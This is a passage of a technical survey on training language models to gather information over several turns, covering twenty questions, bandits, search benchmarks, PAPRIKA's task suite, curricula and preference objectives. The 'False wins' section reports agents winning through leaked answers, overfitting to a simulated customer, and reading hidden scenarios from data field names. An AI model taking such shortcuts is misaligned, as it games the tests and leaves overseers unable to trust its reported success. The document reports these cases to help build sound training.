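# Training language models on multi-turn tasks to gather information strategically

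## Gathering information by acting, and what untrained models do

Training a language model to gather information strategically means adjusting it so that it finds out what it needs before it commits to an answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, called the *context*. Many standard tests put all the relevant information in the context at the start, such as a complete exam question. In practical work, some of that information is usually missing. For example, a patient mentions one symptom of four, a bug report leaves out the version number, or a dispatcher forgets to say that one driver has to be back by ten. A model that answers at once has to guess what is missing, but it can try to find out if it is able to ask a question, run a test or open a file. Since 2024, researchers have fine-tuned models on large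 collections of interactive tasks to make them better at doing this.

The game of twenty questions illustrates most of the problem. One player picks a secret word, such as "apple", and the model has twenty turns to find it by asking yes-or-no questions or guessing words. A *turn* is one action by the model together with the reply. A *task* is one concrete problem with something hidden in it, here guessing "apple", and a *task group* is all the tasks with the same rules, here all games of twenty questions. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, which ends in success or at the turn limit. If the model fails and tries "apple" again with the lost game still in its context, the attempts together form a *trial*. If it moves on to "violin" and then "glacier", carrying over its context or a file of notes, it is working through a *task sequence*. A *trajectory* is the full record of actions and replies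 in an episode or a trial.

The model sees the answers but never the word itself, so the game is *partially observable*, meaning that the player can't see the fact that decides the outcome and has to infer it from the history. Some moves are *exploration*, acting to learn something useful, and others are *exploitation*, acting on what the player already knows in order to score. Asking "Is it alive?" is exploration, while asking "Is it an apple?" on turn eighteen is exploitation, because it uses the earlier answers to make a guess. When the answers change what the model does next but its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same, the change is called *in-context adaptation*.

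The restriction to yes or no matters because a player who could ask "What is the word?" would have nothing to plan. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, a study of people and models playing Battleship, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) point to the same kind of limit on information in Twenty Questions, Guess Who and Mastermind. They value it because it forces players to choose between exploring and exploiting.

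### What a question is worth

Suppose the secret word comes from a list of 1,024 equally likely words. In information theory, the player's uncertainty is measured as *entropy*, which for N equally likely candidates is H = log₂ N bits, so the game starts at 10 bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) scores a question by its *information gain*, the entropy before the question minus the entropy after the answer has ruled out some candidates. If the answer to a question is yes for exactly 512 of the words, either answer leaves 512 candidates. The entropy falls to 9 bits, a gain of 1 bit, which is the highest average gain possible for a yes-or-no question.

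Naming a word outright gains all 10 bits one time in 1,024. The other 1,023 times it strikes a single word off the list and gains about 0.0014 bits. The weighted average is

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits,

roughly a ninetieth of what the halving question yields.

This weighted average is the *expected information gain*, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, write as the current entropy minus the entropy expected after the answer:

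EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer).

A question's realised gain can differ greatly from its expected gain. If 64 of the 1,024 words are fruits, "Is it a fruit?" gains 4 bits if the answer is yes and 0.09 bits if it is no, so its expected gain is 0.34 bits. A player who asks it and hears yes has been lucky, and scoring by realised gain will reward that luck as if it were skill.

A player who halves a list of 1,024 candidate words with each question has one word left after ten questions and can name it with certainty on the eleventh turn. A player who makes twenty direct guesses wins about 2% of the time (20/1,024). Only a guess can win immediately, so the advantage of asking depends on how many turns are left. With T turns, a player who halves the list T − 1 times and then guesses wins with probability 2^(T−1)/1,024 (for T up to 11), while a player who only guesses wins with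 probability T/1,024. The two strategies are equally likely to win with one or two turns. With three turns, asking first wins with probability 4/1,024, compared with 3/1,024 for only guessing. With ten turns, the probabilities are 512/1,024 and 10/1,024.

### Three scales of early loss

Asking a halving question on turn one gives up a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning immediately for a much better chance later. This is a small example of *early sacrifice*, which means accepting a lower chance of success in an early turn, episode or task in exchange for a higher chance afterwards. Within an episode, the gain far outweighs the loss.

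The loss is easier to see across episodes. In a shorter, five-turn version of the game, the model plays twice with the same word and remembers the first game. After four questions that each halve the candidates, it has 64 words and one turn left. If it guesses, it wins the first game 1 time in 64. After a miss, it starts the second game with 63 candidates, asks four more questions and guesses from about four words, with a chance near 1 in 4. If it instead uses the fifth turn for another question, it is certain to lose the first game, but it starts the second with 32 words and can narrow them to two, so it wins half the time. The extra question raises the chance of winning at least once from 27% to 50%. Training that scores each episode alone rewards the guess, but trial-based training can reward the question because it also counts the result of the next attempt.

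The hidden word changes between games in a task sequence, so what the model learned about "apple" doesn't help it with "violin". But it can reuse what it learned about the sort of words on the list, which opening questions split the list evenly, and how the answerer treats borderline cases, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. A model could use turns in an early game to find these things out, though it would do somewhat worse in that game.

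Evidence of how a model behaves on one of these scales does not establish how it behaves on another. A model may be expert at halving the list of possibilities in every game but never sacrifice an episode to gain information, since ordinary training rewards halving the list and penalises losing the game. A model that has learned to sacrifice its first attempt at a puzzle may have learned only that the same puzzle will appear again next.

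### Ways of changing the model

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the model's moves in example trajectories, such as won games, more probable. It does this for every move in the examples, including wasted questions in games that were won.

Preference learning uses a better and a worse trajectory for the same task to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. PAPRIKA, a 2025 method for training on many such games, combined preference learning with supervised fine-tuning.

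Policy-gradient reinforcement learning lets the model play, scores the result and makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more probable. The size of each adjustment depends on the *advantage*, which is how far the score exceeded the expected score. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates the expected score by running the same task several times. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model wins two of eight games (reward 1) and loses six (reward 0), the mean is 0.25, each win has an advantage of about +1.7 and each loss about −0.6. If it wins or loses all eight, every advantage is zero and the task provides no learning signal. In the basic form, every move in a winning game receives the same credit, whether or not it helped.

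### The bandit experiment of 2024

In the following studies, researchers tested how well models explore when used as their developers released them, changing only the prompts. "Untrained" here means only that the researchers did no further training. Developers rarely publish what went into a commercial model, and its training may have included interactive tasks.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gave an early systematic answer by testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandits, the simplest setting in which exploring can mean giving up reward. A bandit has several arms, each of which gives a reward with a fixed, unknown probability, and the player learns about an arm only by pulling it. In the main version, the models played 100 rounds with five arms, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The many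 prompt designs differed in the cover story, the form of the history, hints about exploring, and whether the model reasoned in writing before choosing.

The usual failure, called a *suffix failure*, was to settle on an inferior arm after a few pulls and never return to the best one. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of twenty 500-round runs. Further play doesn't correct this, because a player who never pulls the best arm collects no evidence that it is best. In the 100-round comparison, standard bandit algorithms almost never failed this way, while a purely greedy rule did so about half the time. With some prompts, the model instead kept pulling all arms about equally and never narrowed them down.

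Only one combination worked: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning and a table of each arm's average payout, computed by outside code. With the raw history in place of the table, GPT-4 never chose the best arm after the halfway point in 12% of forty 200-round runs, compared with 3% with the table. Most of the GPT-4 configurations had only ten runs, and all three models are long out of date. The study still matters for its conclusion that complex settings may require training because nobody can precompute the right summary there.

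### Committing too early

Two years later the same fault turned up in newer models, in tasks where exploring was cheaper. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave each model a fixed budget of queries and scored only the best result it found. A poor query therefore cost nothing except its place in the budget. Each task contained a trap:

- In HillSearch the model looks for the maximum of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one narrow peak about four times as high.
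- In TreeSearch it uncovers rewards node by node in a tree where trap branches pay early and then level off, while good branches start low and keep rising.
- In MaxSatSearch it sets fifteen true-or-false variables to satisfy 120 hidden clauses, of which 80 are copies of a single clause on four variables, so that small changes elsewhere reveal nothing about the clause that counts most.

For comparison the researchers wrote baselines of a few lines each. The HillSearch one spends 80% of its budget on scattered points and the rest near the best of them. With 48 queries, the average scores as a share of the maximum were:

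| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B scattered its first six queries and placed the other 42 around low hills it had already found. In TreeSearch, it tended to follow any branch it entered to the end, whether the branch was good or bad. Larger budgets helped Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-mini, the two models tested for this, much less than they helped the baselines.

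JafariRaviz and colleagues strengthened the diagnosis by dividing the 48 queries among up to four separate runs and keeping the best result. This usually beat a single run, even though a single run could have issued the same queries. With four runs of twelve, GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.94 on TreeSearch. Starting over helped more than keeping what the model had learned by query twelve, which is hard to explain unless its own history was keeping it stuck. Replacing the full record with six periodic summaries also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch.

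The table supports only limited conclusions. The researchers designed the traps and chose the baselines' settings, so the tasks favour broad search by construction. GPT-5 ran only at its lowest reasoning effort, but more reasoning did not reliably improve results, since GPT-5-mini did worse on two of the tasks at medium effort.

### Stopping too soon, and asking too much

In many practical tasks the model also decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a suite of 5,251 problems, and for most of its domains they can compute exactly what information is missing. In a logic problem, for example, the model is given rules about a fictional Alice and a few facts, and must determine whether some further attribute holds. It may ask about one other attribute per turn. The researchers define k as the smallest number of values that guarantees an answer. They also record *final sufficiency*,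 which is whether the values the model collected determine the answer.

They separate this from accuracy because a model can answer correctly without asking any questions. On MediQ, an older medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right option in roughly 60 to 70% of cases using only the incomplete opening information.

The models in the main comparison included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, several Qwen models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They almost always recognised that something was missing but misjudged how much. When two values were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. On logic problems with k = 3, Gemini 3 Flash asked 2.8 questions on average and had enough information in 41% of episodes, yet it answered correctly in 68%. The answers are yes or no, so guessing at random whenever it lacked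 enough information would have produced about 70%.

GPT-5 gathered enough information in 96% of the same problems, but in 82% of episodes it kept asking questions after the answer was determined. Both faults come from judging poorly when the evidence is complete, and GPT-5's was the safer one on these problems. The ranking of the models differs between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers ran on fewer settings, gathered enough information in 38% of the three-value logic problems. On gene-network problems with four missing values, it did so in 91%, compared with 63% for GPT-5.

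To test how much of the shortfall comes from stopping early, the researchers rejected any answer that came before k questions. Sufficiency on the k = 3 logic problems rose from 28% to 53% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and from 56% to 66% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, already above 80%, barely changed. So the weaker models could often find useful questions when made to continue. However, this remedy requires the true k, which a user would not have. A bad opening question mattered surprisingly little. In the logic problems, 12 of 14 models that asked a bad first question and a good second one ended within five percentage points of those that asked a good question first.

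Twenty questions proved hard for the models. With GPT-5-mini as the answerer, GPT-5 identified 54% of 111 common animals, places and foods, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Flash and 23% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. GPT-5 fell to 40% with a Qwen model answering, so the score depends partly on the answerer. Early questions eliminated most candidates, but later ones often failed to distinguish between similar candidates. Huang and colleagues also gave different models the same completed question-and-answer records and asked each to name the word. Stronger models named it more often, so the questions in some lost games had been good enough to identify the word.

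Pedrozo and colleagues saw a stronger version of this in a game with forty large cities, where the initial uncertainty is log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. Each model played 120 games of at most thirty turns, and a separate model removed the cities ruled out by each answer. When the player saw only the conversation and no list of candidates, written reasoning helped the Qwen models greatly. Qwen3-8B won 94% of games with it, gaining 0.41 bits per turn, and 8% without it, gaining 0.17 bits per turn. Written reasoning was not necessary for playing well, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of games without it.

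In the games Qwen3-8B lost, the answers had removed an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits of uncertainty by the end. That left the equivalent of one or two cities, yet the model still could not name the right one. This is partly because it never saw the list of forty, so many more cities remained possible given the information it had. But at 0.17 bits a turn, most of its questions must have ruled out little or nothing.

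The same study extracted the questions that the reasoning models considered and rejected. It compared questions by realised gain, which depends on answers the models did not have when choosing, so the figures overstate how badly they chose. In the games without a list, the question that Qwen3-30B-Thinking chose gained 0.43 bits on average, while the best one it had considered averaged 0.88. When the models could see the list, the best candidates averaged as much as 1.40 bits, although the expected gain from a yes-or-no question is at most 1 bit.

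### From one attempt to the next

All of this concerns turns within an episode. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, looked at the longer scale as well, and the contrast is instructive. (Their vocabulary is the reverse of the one used here: their "episode" is a run of ten "trials".)

Their short task, Feature World, presents objects that differ in colour and shape. One feature earns a reward, and the model has as many tries as a perfect player could need. Over 200 games per condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched the perfect player or came very close. When the reward depended on a combination, such as blue and cube, most models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than the perfect player, and GPT-4o did no better than random choice once there were more than seven colours. Untrained models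 can thus search efficiently when the hypotheses are few and easy to list.

In Alchemy, the longer task, potions turn stones into more or less valuable ones according to hidden rules. The rules stay fixed for ten rounds while the stones and potions change, so a player can experiment early and profit later. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat a simple rule with no memory, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. None of the four did significantly better on average in the last five rounds than in the first round, in Gemini's case partly because its first round was already good. With only ten runs per condition, the results can't rule out a modest gain.

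When the researchers asked the models to summarise their observations after each round, all but o4-mini then scored significantly higher in later rounds. When the hidden rules changed without notice after round ten, Gemini and Claude recovered with summaries and some background information but collapsed without them, even though the evidence they needed was in their context either way. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the ability is latent, which fits the summary effects in the bandit and search experiments. These results do not show that a model would accept a worse first round in order to learn more. The study did not test this, and scores can rise across rounds simply because information accumulates.

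### Where things stood in late 2026

Most of these models are at least a generation old, so current models may score differently. A newer benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), puts a model into unfamiliar environments where it has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. It measures how efficiently the model uses its actions compared with people.

Models were still weak at asking people for missing facts in November 2026, when *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator, calibrated on 79 sessions with human participants, held facts that appeared in neither the request nor the records. An optimisation solver determined which of those facts changed the best plan. Many of the facts that did had a "twin" that sounded just as important but changed nothing.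 For example, requiring vehicle 1 to be back by 10:00 alters the routes, but requiring vehicle 2 to be back by 10:40 does not.

The instructions said that the models' initial plan would be carried out and scored, so they should ask questions first. But 58 to 98% of initial plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28% when the models received every fact at the start. The models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that did not, so their questions were only slightly better at finding relevant facts than questions that ignored the plan. The models produced much better plans when they revised ones that had been rejected.

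One plausible reason is that it is seldom clear from an incomplete request what is missing. Huang and colleagues observe that a model can silently assume values for details it didn't ask about, and that such an assumption then affects every later turn and becomes visible only in the final answer, if at all.

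## Building the training tasks and choosing which to sample

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train models on artificial tasks, using a method called PAPRIKA. They built these tasks because ordinary text contains few records of someone finding out a fact step by step, and because a model that practised on real customers or patients would make serious mistakes.

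Tajwar and colleagues set four requirements for the tasks. Each task has to work in text alone, run over several turns and hide something that the model has to uncover by acting. The tasks also have to differ enough that no single strategy works for all of them. A model trained only on twenty questions might learn narrow habits, such as opening with "Is it alive?", that would not help it play Battleship. Having several turns is not enough by itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations, it got worse at every task group, perhaps because such conversations seldom require the model to find anything out.

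### PAPRIKA's ten task groups

| Task group | Turn limit | Training tasks | Test tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | 20 | 1,499 | 367 | language model |
| Guess my city | 20 | 500 | 185 | language model |
| Customer service | 20 | 628 | 200 | language model |
| Murder mystery | 20 | 203 | 50 | language model |
| Wordle | 6 | 1,515 | 800 | program |
| Cellular automata | 6 | 1,000 | 500 | program |
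| Mastermind | 12 | 1,000 | 500 | program |
| Battleship | 20 | 1,000 | 200 | program |
| Minesweeper | 20 | 1,000 | 200 | program |
| Bandit (find the best arm) | 21 | 81 | 1 | program |

The groups of tasks differ in what the model can learn from a turn. In guess my city, it may ask open questions, such as what the city is famous for, but can't ask for the city's name. In customer service, it questions a simulated customer who may, for example, have a beeping refrigerator and not know that the door is ajar. In Wordle and Mastermind, it learns from the reply to each guess, which shows how close the guess was.

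The tasks also differ in how risky it is to explore. A useless question in twenty questions wastes one turn, while a careless move in Minesweeper can lose the game. In Battleship, the three ships cover eleven cells and the model has twenty shots, so it can miss nine times and still sink all three.

In the bandit group, exploring carries no penalty, because the model pulls arms for twenty turns and is scored only on which arm it then names as best. In the 2024 bandit experiment, by contrast, every pull earned or lost reward. Tajwar and colleagues made the change to keep games short, but it removes the trade-off between exploring and earning reward. Since every group scores a single episode, the suite can reward a model for sacrificing an early guess to gain information, but not for sacrificing a whole episode.

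In the cellular automata group, the model receives a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and the row that a hidden rule turned it into. The rule sets each cell's new value from the old values of the cell and its left and right neighbours, with the two ends of the row counting as neighbours. Three binary values have eight combinations, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

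In one example, the row 111110001 turns into 000001011. The first cell is a 1 with a 1 on each side, since the last cell counts as its left neighbour, and it becomes 0, so the table's entry for 111 is 0. The sixth cell is a 0 with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right, and it becomes 1, so the entry for 100 is 1. The model gets up to three such pairs of rows and has to write out the whole table. If its table gives a wrong output, the program runs the table on the same inputs and shows the results beside the correct ones, and the model tries again.

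This task imitates writing code to pass given tests. The table is the code, the pairs of rows are the tests, and the program acts as the interpreter that shows what the code actually did. The table only has to pass the tests, so the program accepts either value for the entry 101 in this example, because that combination never appears in the three inputs.

However, the model starts with all the information it needs to win. From a failed guess, it learns nothing new about the hidden rule, only where its own reasoning went wrong. This group therefore trains correction from feedback more than information gathering.

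### Programs and language models as the other player

Fixed programs run six of the groups. In the other four, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, responds to the model being trained, because no simple program could answer every question that model might ask. Tajwar and colleagues found programs more reliable when fixed rules could produce the replies, since GPT-4o-mini could not mark Wordle guesses accurately.

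*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agent training in general. Environments written in code behave the same way every time and give rewards that a program can check, but they cover only what someone can specify in code. A language model can also imitate a search engine, but it behaves less predictably. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses 1,000 generated code environments backed by databases, because simulation by language models is costly and prone to making things up.

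How well a language model simulates an environment depends heavily on whether the action changes anything. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of an environment, an action and the code that carries it out, and asked them to predict the reply and the new state. When the action changed nothing, the models got the state right in 97 to 100% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 got it right in 22% of cases when one or two values changed, and in 8.5% when three to six did. In 76.5% of those harder cases, its visible reply still matched the true one exactly. An agent training in such a simulation would usually see a correct reply while the underlying state was wrong.

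PAPRIKA's model-run groups mostly avoid this difficulty because the secret word, the city and the culprit stay fixed during a game. But the simulating model can still give a poor answer, which makes a lost game harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues point out that with a simulated user, a failure may come from a bad question or an uninformative reply. They use a program to supply the answers in their own mathematics, logic and gene-network problems.

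The choice of answering model made little difference to players' results in *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a twenty-questions benchmark about physical objects. Three answering models agreed with human labels on 85 to 95.5% of 300 questions. One of them, Qwen3-14B, erred most on size comparisons, such as whether an object is larger than a shoebox. Replacing it with GPT-5 changed the success rates of six players by at most 2.6 percentage points and did not change their ranking.

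### False wins

A wrong answer in the middle of a game makes the task harder, but labelling a lost game as a win is worse because training then makes the losing moves more probable.

Tajwar and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes announced success when the player had not named the secret topic, and sometimes gave the answer away. In one game of guess my city, Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training, guessed Santiago de Cuba. GPT-4o-mini replied that the city was actually Camagüey, although its instructions said in capitals never to reveal the name. Llama then repeated "Camagüey" in a closing message, and the game counted as a win.

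Two filters catch most such cases. In twenty questions, a program checks that each reply is "yes", "no" or "Goal reached", and discards the game if none of five attempts produces one of these. In all four groups, GPT-4o-mini also acts as a judge in a separate conversation, where it receives the hidden answer and the player's message and decides whether that message really wins. For example, asking whether an invention has wheels doesn't count as naming a car. In murder mystery the outcome depends entirely on the judge, because the environment is instructed to reply "Goal reached" to any final accusation, right or wrong.

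Tajwar and colleagues then read 200 randomly chosen wins and found that three (1.5%) were false, so the true rate is plausibly between about 0.3% and 4%. The larger GPT-4o made fewer mistakes as the environment, but it was too expensive to use throughout.

The example prompts suggest why the judge accepted the Camagüey game. They include only the player's latest message, which named the right city, and not the reply that leaked it. Without the earlier replies, the judge also can't catch a wrong "yes" or "no". It only removes false wins, so a correct guess that the environment rejected still counts as a loss. GPT-4o-mini often caused such losses by treating Kiev and Kyiv as different cities.

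Agents can exploit a simulated user even when the success labels are correct. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents serve simulated customers by changing records in a database, and a program judges success by comparing the final database with the intended one. The agents still adapted to the simulated customer's habits of speech. When the simulator ran at a low *temperature*, which makes a model's wording more predictable, training reward rose faster and higher, but performance on a separate customer-service benchmark got worse. With a more varied simulator, performance stayed stable.

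PAPRIKA's simulator runs at temperature zero, the most predictable setting, which keeps comparisons between players fair. The risk is probably smaller there than in LOGIGEN, because Llama played the games in the main PAPRIKA dataset before any training, and so did not practise against the simulator while its weights were changing.

Programs can leak answers as well. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents are supposed to work out hidden causes by running experiments, but some read the hidden scenario from the name of a data field. The fix was to mask the name. Such a leak would be especially harmful in training meant to teach information gathering, because agents could win fastest by skipping the experiments.

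### New words and new games

A second suite, much smaller than PAPRIKA's, makes a stricter separation between training and testing. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, built it for ORBIT, a method that trains a model over three attempts at the same task. The five training games, with the limit on steps per attempt, are:

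- rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden tendencies (5)
- Minesweeper (8)
- Hangman (10)
- Wordle (10)
- a simplified Blackjack in which the player chooses cards by position from a face-down deck (4).

Each has 512 instances. The two test games, with 256 instances each, are Mastermind (3) and a maze in which the model sees only the four neighbouring cells (9).

The limit on guesses in ORBIT's Mastermind task is tight enough to make a second attempt useful. The code consists of three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes. Each guess receives one of nine possible markings, one of which means a win. The first guess can be right for only one code, the second for up to eight (one for each non-winning marking), and the third for up to 64. With three guesses, even perfect play therefore wins the first attempt for at most 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 of the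 120 codes.

An attempt scores 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues ignore points that a game awards for partial progress, because a model could learn to collect them without finishing and because games with larger point totals would have more influence on the weights. But a failed attempt that uncovered nearly everything then scores the same as one that uncovered nothing. Information has value under this reward only if it leads to a win, in the same attempt or a later one. PAPRIKA also counts turns when ranking trajectories, so it favours quick wins over slow ones.

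PAPRIKA's ordinary test sets contain new words, cities and grids for games that the model trained on. A model can do well on these because it has learned the game. For example, a good opening word in Wordle is useful whatever the secret word is. In a new game, the model has to work out from the rules and the replies which moves are informative. Tajwar and colleagues also test this, by training on nine groups of tasks and testing on the tenth. Lin and colleagues exclude new instances of the training games from their tests, along with variants such as Wordle with longer words. They argue that success on these quickly approaches its ceiling, which makes it hard to distinguish adaptation from memorised play.

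But a test task can be more or less new to the model. ORBIT trains on Wordle and tests on Mastermind, and both games mark a guess for correct symbols in correct and incorrect positions. ORBIT's maze is less like any of the training games. When PAPRIKA removes twenty questions from training, it still trains on guess my city, a similar game. The underlying models' earlier training data also very probably included text about mazes and Mastermind.

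Success on one unfamiliar game is also weak evidence of success on the next. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents trained in one environment on several others. Training usually improved performance in the other environments but sometimes reduced it, and the effect depended strongly on the target environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents generalize better when their training environments have states that contain more information and tasks that require more planning. If so, adding another simple guessing game to a suite may help less than adding a richer environment.

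### Choosing which tasks to play

In PAPRIKA, playing the games takes more resources than updating the model. Each training task needs twenty games, or a hundred in Mastermind, and Tajwar and colleagues spent about $20,000 on calls to models. If Llama loses every game of a task, it has no good trajectory to learn from, and if it wins every game in the same way, there is nothing to compare. The researchers therefore designed a *curriculum*, a procedure for choosing what to train on next. They assumed that tasks in the same group are about equally instructive, so a few of them indicate how instructive the rest are.

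1. Choose a group with the rule given below, and draw one task from it at random.
2. Play the task several times and compute its learning potential, ν = standard deviation of the scores / mean score.
3. Add the result to the group's running average.
4. Repeat for the planned number of tasks, then build the training data from all the games and update the model.

The rule in the first step comes from bandit theory, with each group treated as an arm. It picks the group with the highest *upper confidence bound*,

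average ν of the group + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of tasks drawn from that group and N the number drawn from all groups. The second term is large when n is small, so a group that looked poor on its first few tasks gets another chance.

Dividing by the mean is meant to make groups with different scoring scales comparable. It has an odd effect when the score is simply 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the model wins with probability p, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

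ν = √(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p).

This is 0.33 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5 and 4.36 at p = 0.05, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With 0/1 scores, the curriculum would therefore favor nearly impossible tasks, where the model learns nothing from most games. The standard deviation alone would be highest at p = 0.5. If the model lost all its games, ν would be 0/0, which is undefined.

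In their experiment, Tajwar and colleagues used the number of turns instead of the score and counted a failure as 20 turns, the maximum in twenty questions. A task the model always fails then has a mean of 20 and no spread, so ν is 0. The table compares the two versions, assuming that every win takes ten turns and omitting a small-sample correction of about 1%. The last column gives the chance that twenty games include at least one win and one loss.

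| Chance of winning | ν from 0/1 scores | ν from turn counts | Both a win and a loss in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 0.11 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 18% |

Turn counts solve the problem because a hard task now has a high mean, which lowers ν. They also raise ν for tasks where the model's speed varies. If the model always guesses a word, but takes 4 turns half the time and 12 turns the other half, ν is 0.5, higher than any value in the turn-count column. This suits a method that can learn from a quick win paired with a slow one, but it shifts sampling towards tasks the model can already solve.

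Tajwar and colleagues tested the curriculum only on the game twenty questions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training topics into the curriculum's three groups, with 477 easy, 726 medium and 296 hard. In each of three rounds, the curriculum chose 250 topics, the current model played each one twenty times, and training on the results produced the model for the next round. Compared with uniform random sampling, the curriculum raised average success by 1.4 percentage points and pass@4, the share of topics guessed in at least one of four attempts, by 3.3 points.

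One likely reason for such a small gain is that the rule stays fairly close to even sampling at this scale. Suppose the three groups had average potentials of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. Over 250 draws, the second term of the rule would limit the split to about 114, 84 and 52, so the group with half the potential of the best one would still get nearly half as many draws. The result also depends on whether the topics GPT-4o-mini rates as hard are hard for Llama. The curriculum has not been tested on choosing among ten different games, which was the original reason for making their scores comparable.

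Later curricula also treat task selection as a bandit problem, but they account for the model changing during the search. A group of tasks that was too hard at first can become learnable and later too easy, so an average over its whole history can be misleading. PAPRIKA largely avoids this problem within a round because the model's weights stay fixed until all the games for that round are complete. *DUMP* (2025) also uses upper confidence bounds, while *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) continually updates its estimate of each problem category's value as the model learns. *PAC* (2026) uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each group from the current evidence and picks the group with the highest.

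## Learning from ranked trajectories

In PAPRIKA, Tajwar and colleagues train a model by ranking its own games. They have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, play each task many times, then train it to play more like its best game and less like a worse one. The method uses only the result of each game and the number of turns it took, so it needs no expert to copy and no score for individual questions.

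### From twenty games to one pair

Twenty games of the same task are useful only if they differ. The researchers therefore sample at a high temperature (1.5) and keep the text coherent with a filter called min-p, which removes every token (a word or piece of a word) that is less than 30% as probable as the most likely token. This lets the games vary where several continuations make sense. When the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, the filter removes all the alternatives, but when it has a probability of 0.05, as it might at the start of a new question, every token above 0.015 stays available.

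The games are used to build two datasets. For each task, the fine-tuning set includes one successful game for each distinct number of turns. If Llama found a word in 8, 11, 11 and 17 turns, three of those games are included. The preference set has one pair of games per task. The preferred game is the fastest success, and the rejected game is chosen at random from those that failed or took substantially longer. Choosing the rejected game at random gave more varied data and better results than using the worst game.

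| Task group | Preference pairs | Games for fine-tuning | Tasks won at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (find the best arm) | 80 | 621 | 100.0% |
| Customer service | 603 | 1,467 | 96.0% |
| Guess my city | 479 | 2,576 | 95.8% |
| Murder mystery | 193 | 435 | 95.1% |
| Twenty questions | 1,259 | 6,257 | 84.0% |
| Cellular automata | 715 | 1,780 | 73.7% |
| Minesweeper | 465 | 1,089 | 46.6% |
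| Wordle | 687 | 1,453 | 45.3% |
| Battleship | 390 | 614 | 39.8% |
| Mastermind | 389 | 889 | 38.9% |
| Total | 5,260 | 17,181 | |

Neither set includes games from tasks that Llama never won, so more than half of the Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship and Minesweeper tasks are missing. Twenty questions and guess my city make up just over half of the fine-tuning games.

### The three objectives

Training first uses a supervised objective on the winning games. For one game it is

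SFT = (1/n) × Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the text the model wrote on turn t, hₜ is everything that came before it, π is the probability the model gives to that text, and n is the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole game. Increasing this quantity makes the winning moves more probable. Dividing by n gives a win in 17 turns as much weight as a win in 8, so this stage rewards success and ignores speed.

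The second objective is a multi-turn version of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which compares the two games in a pair. For each game, let

Δ(game) = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | hₜ)],

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the initial model. Δ is positive if training has made the game's moves more probable than they were under that copy, and negative if it has made them less probable. The objective is

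DPO = log σ(β × [Δ(winner) − Δ(loser)]),

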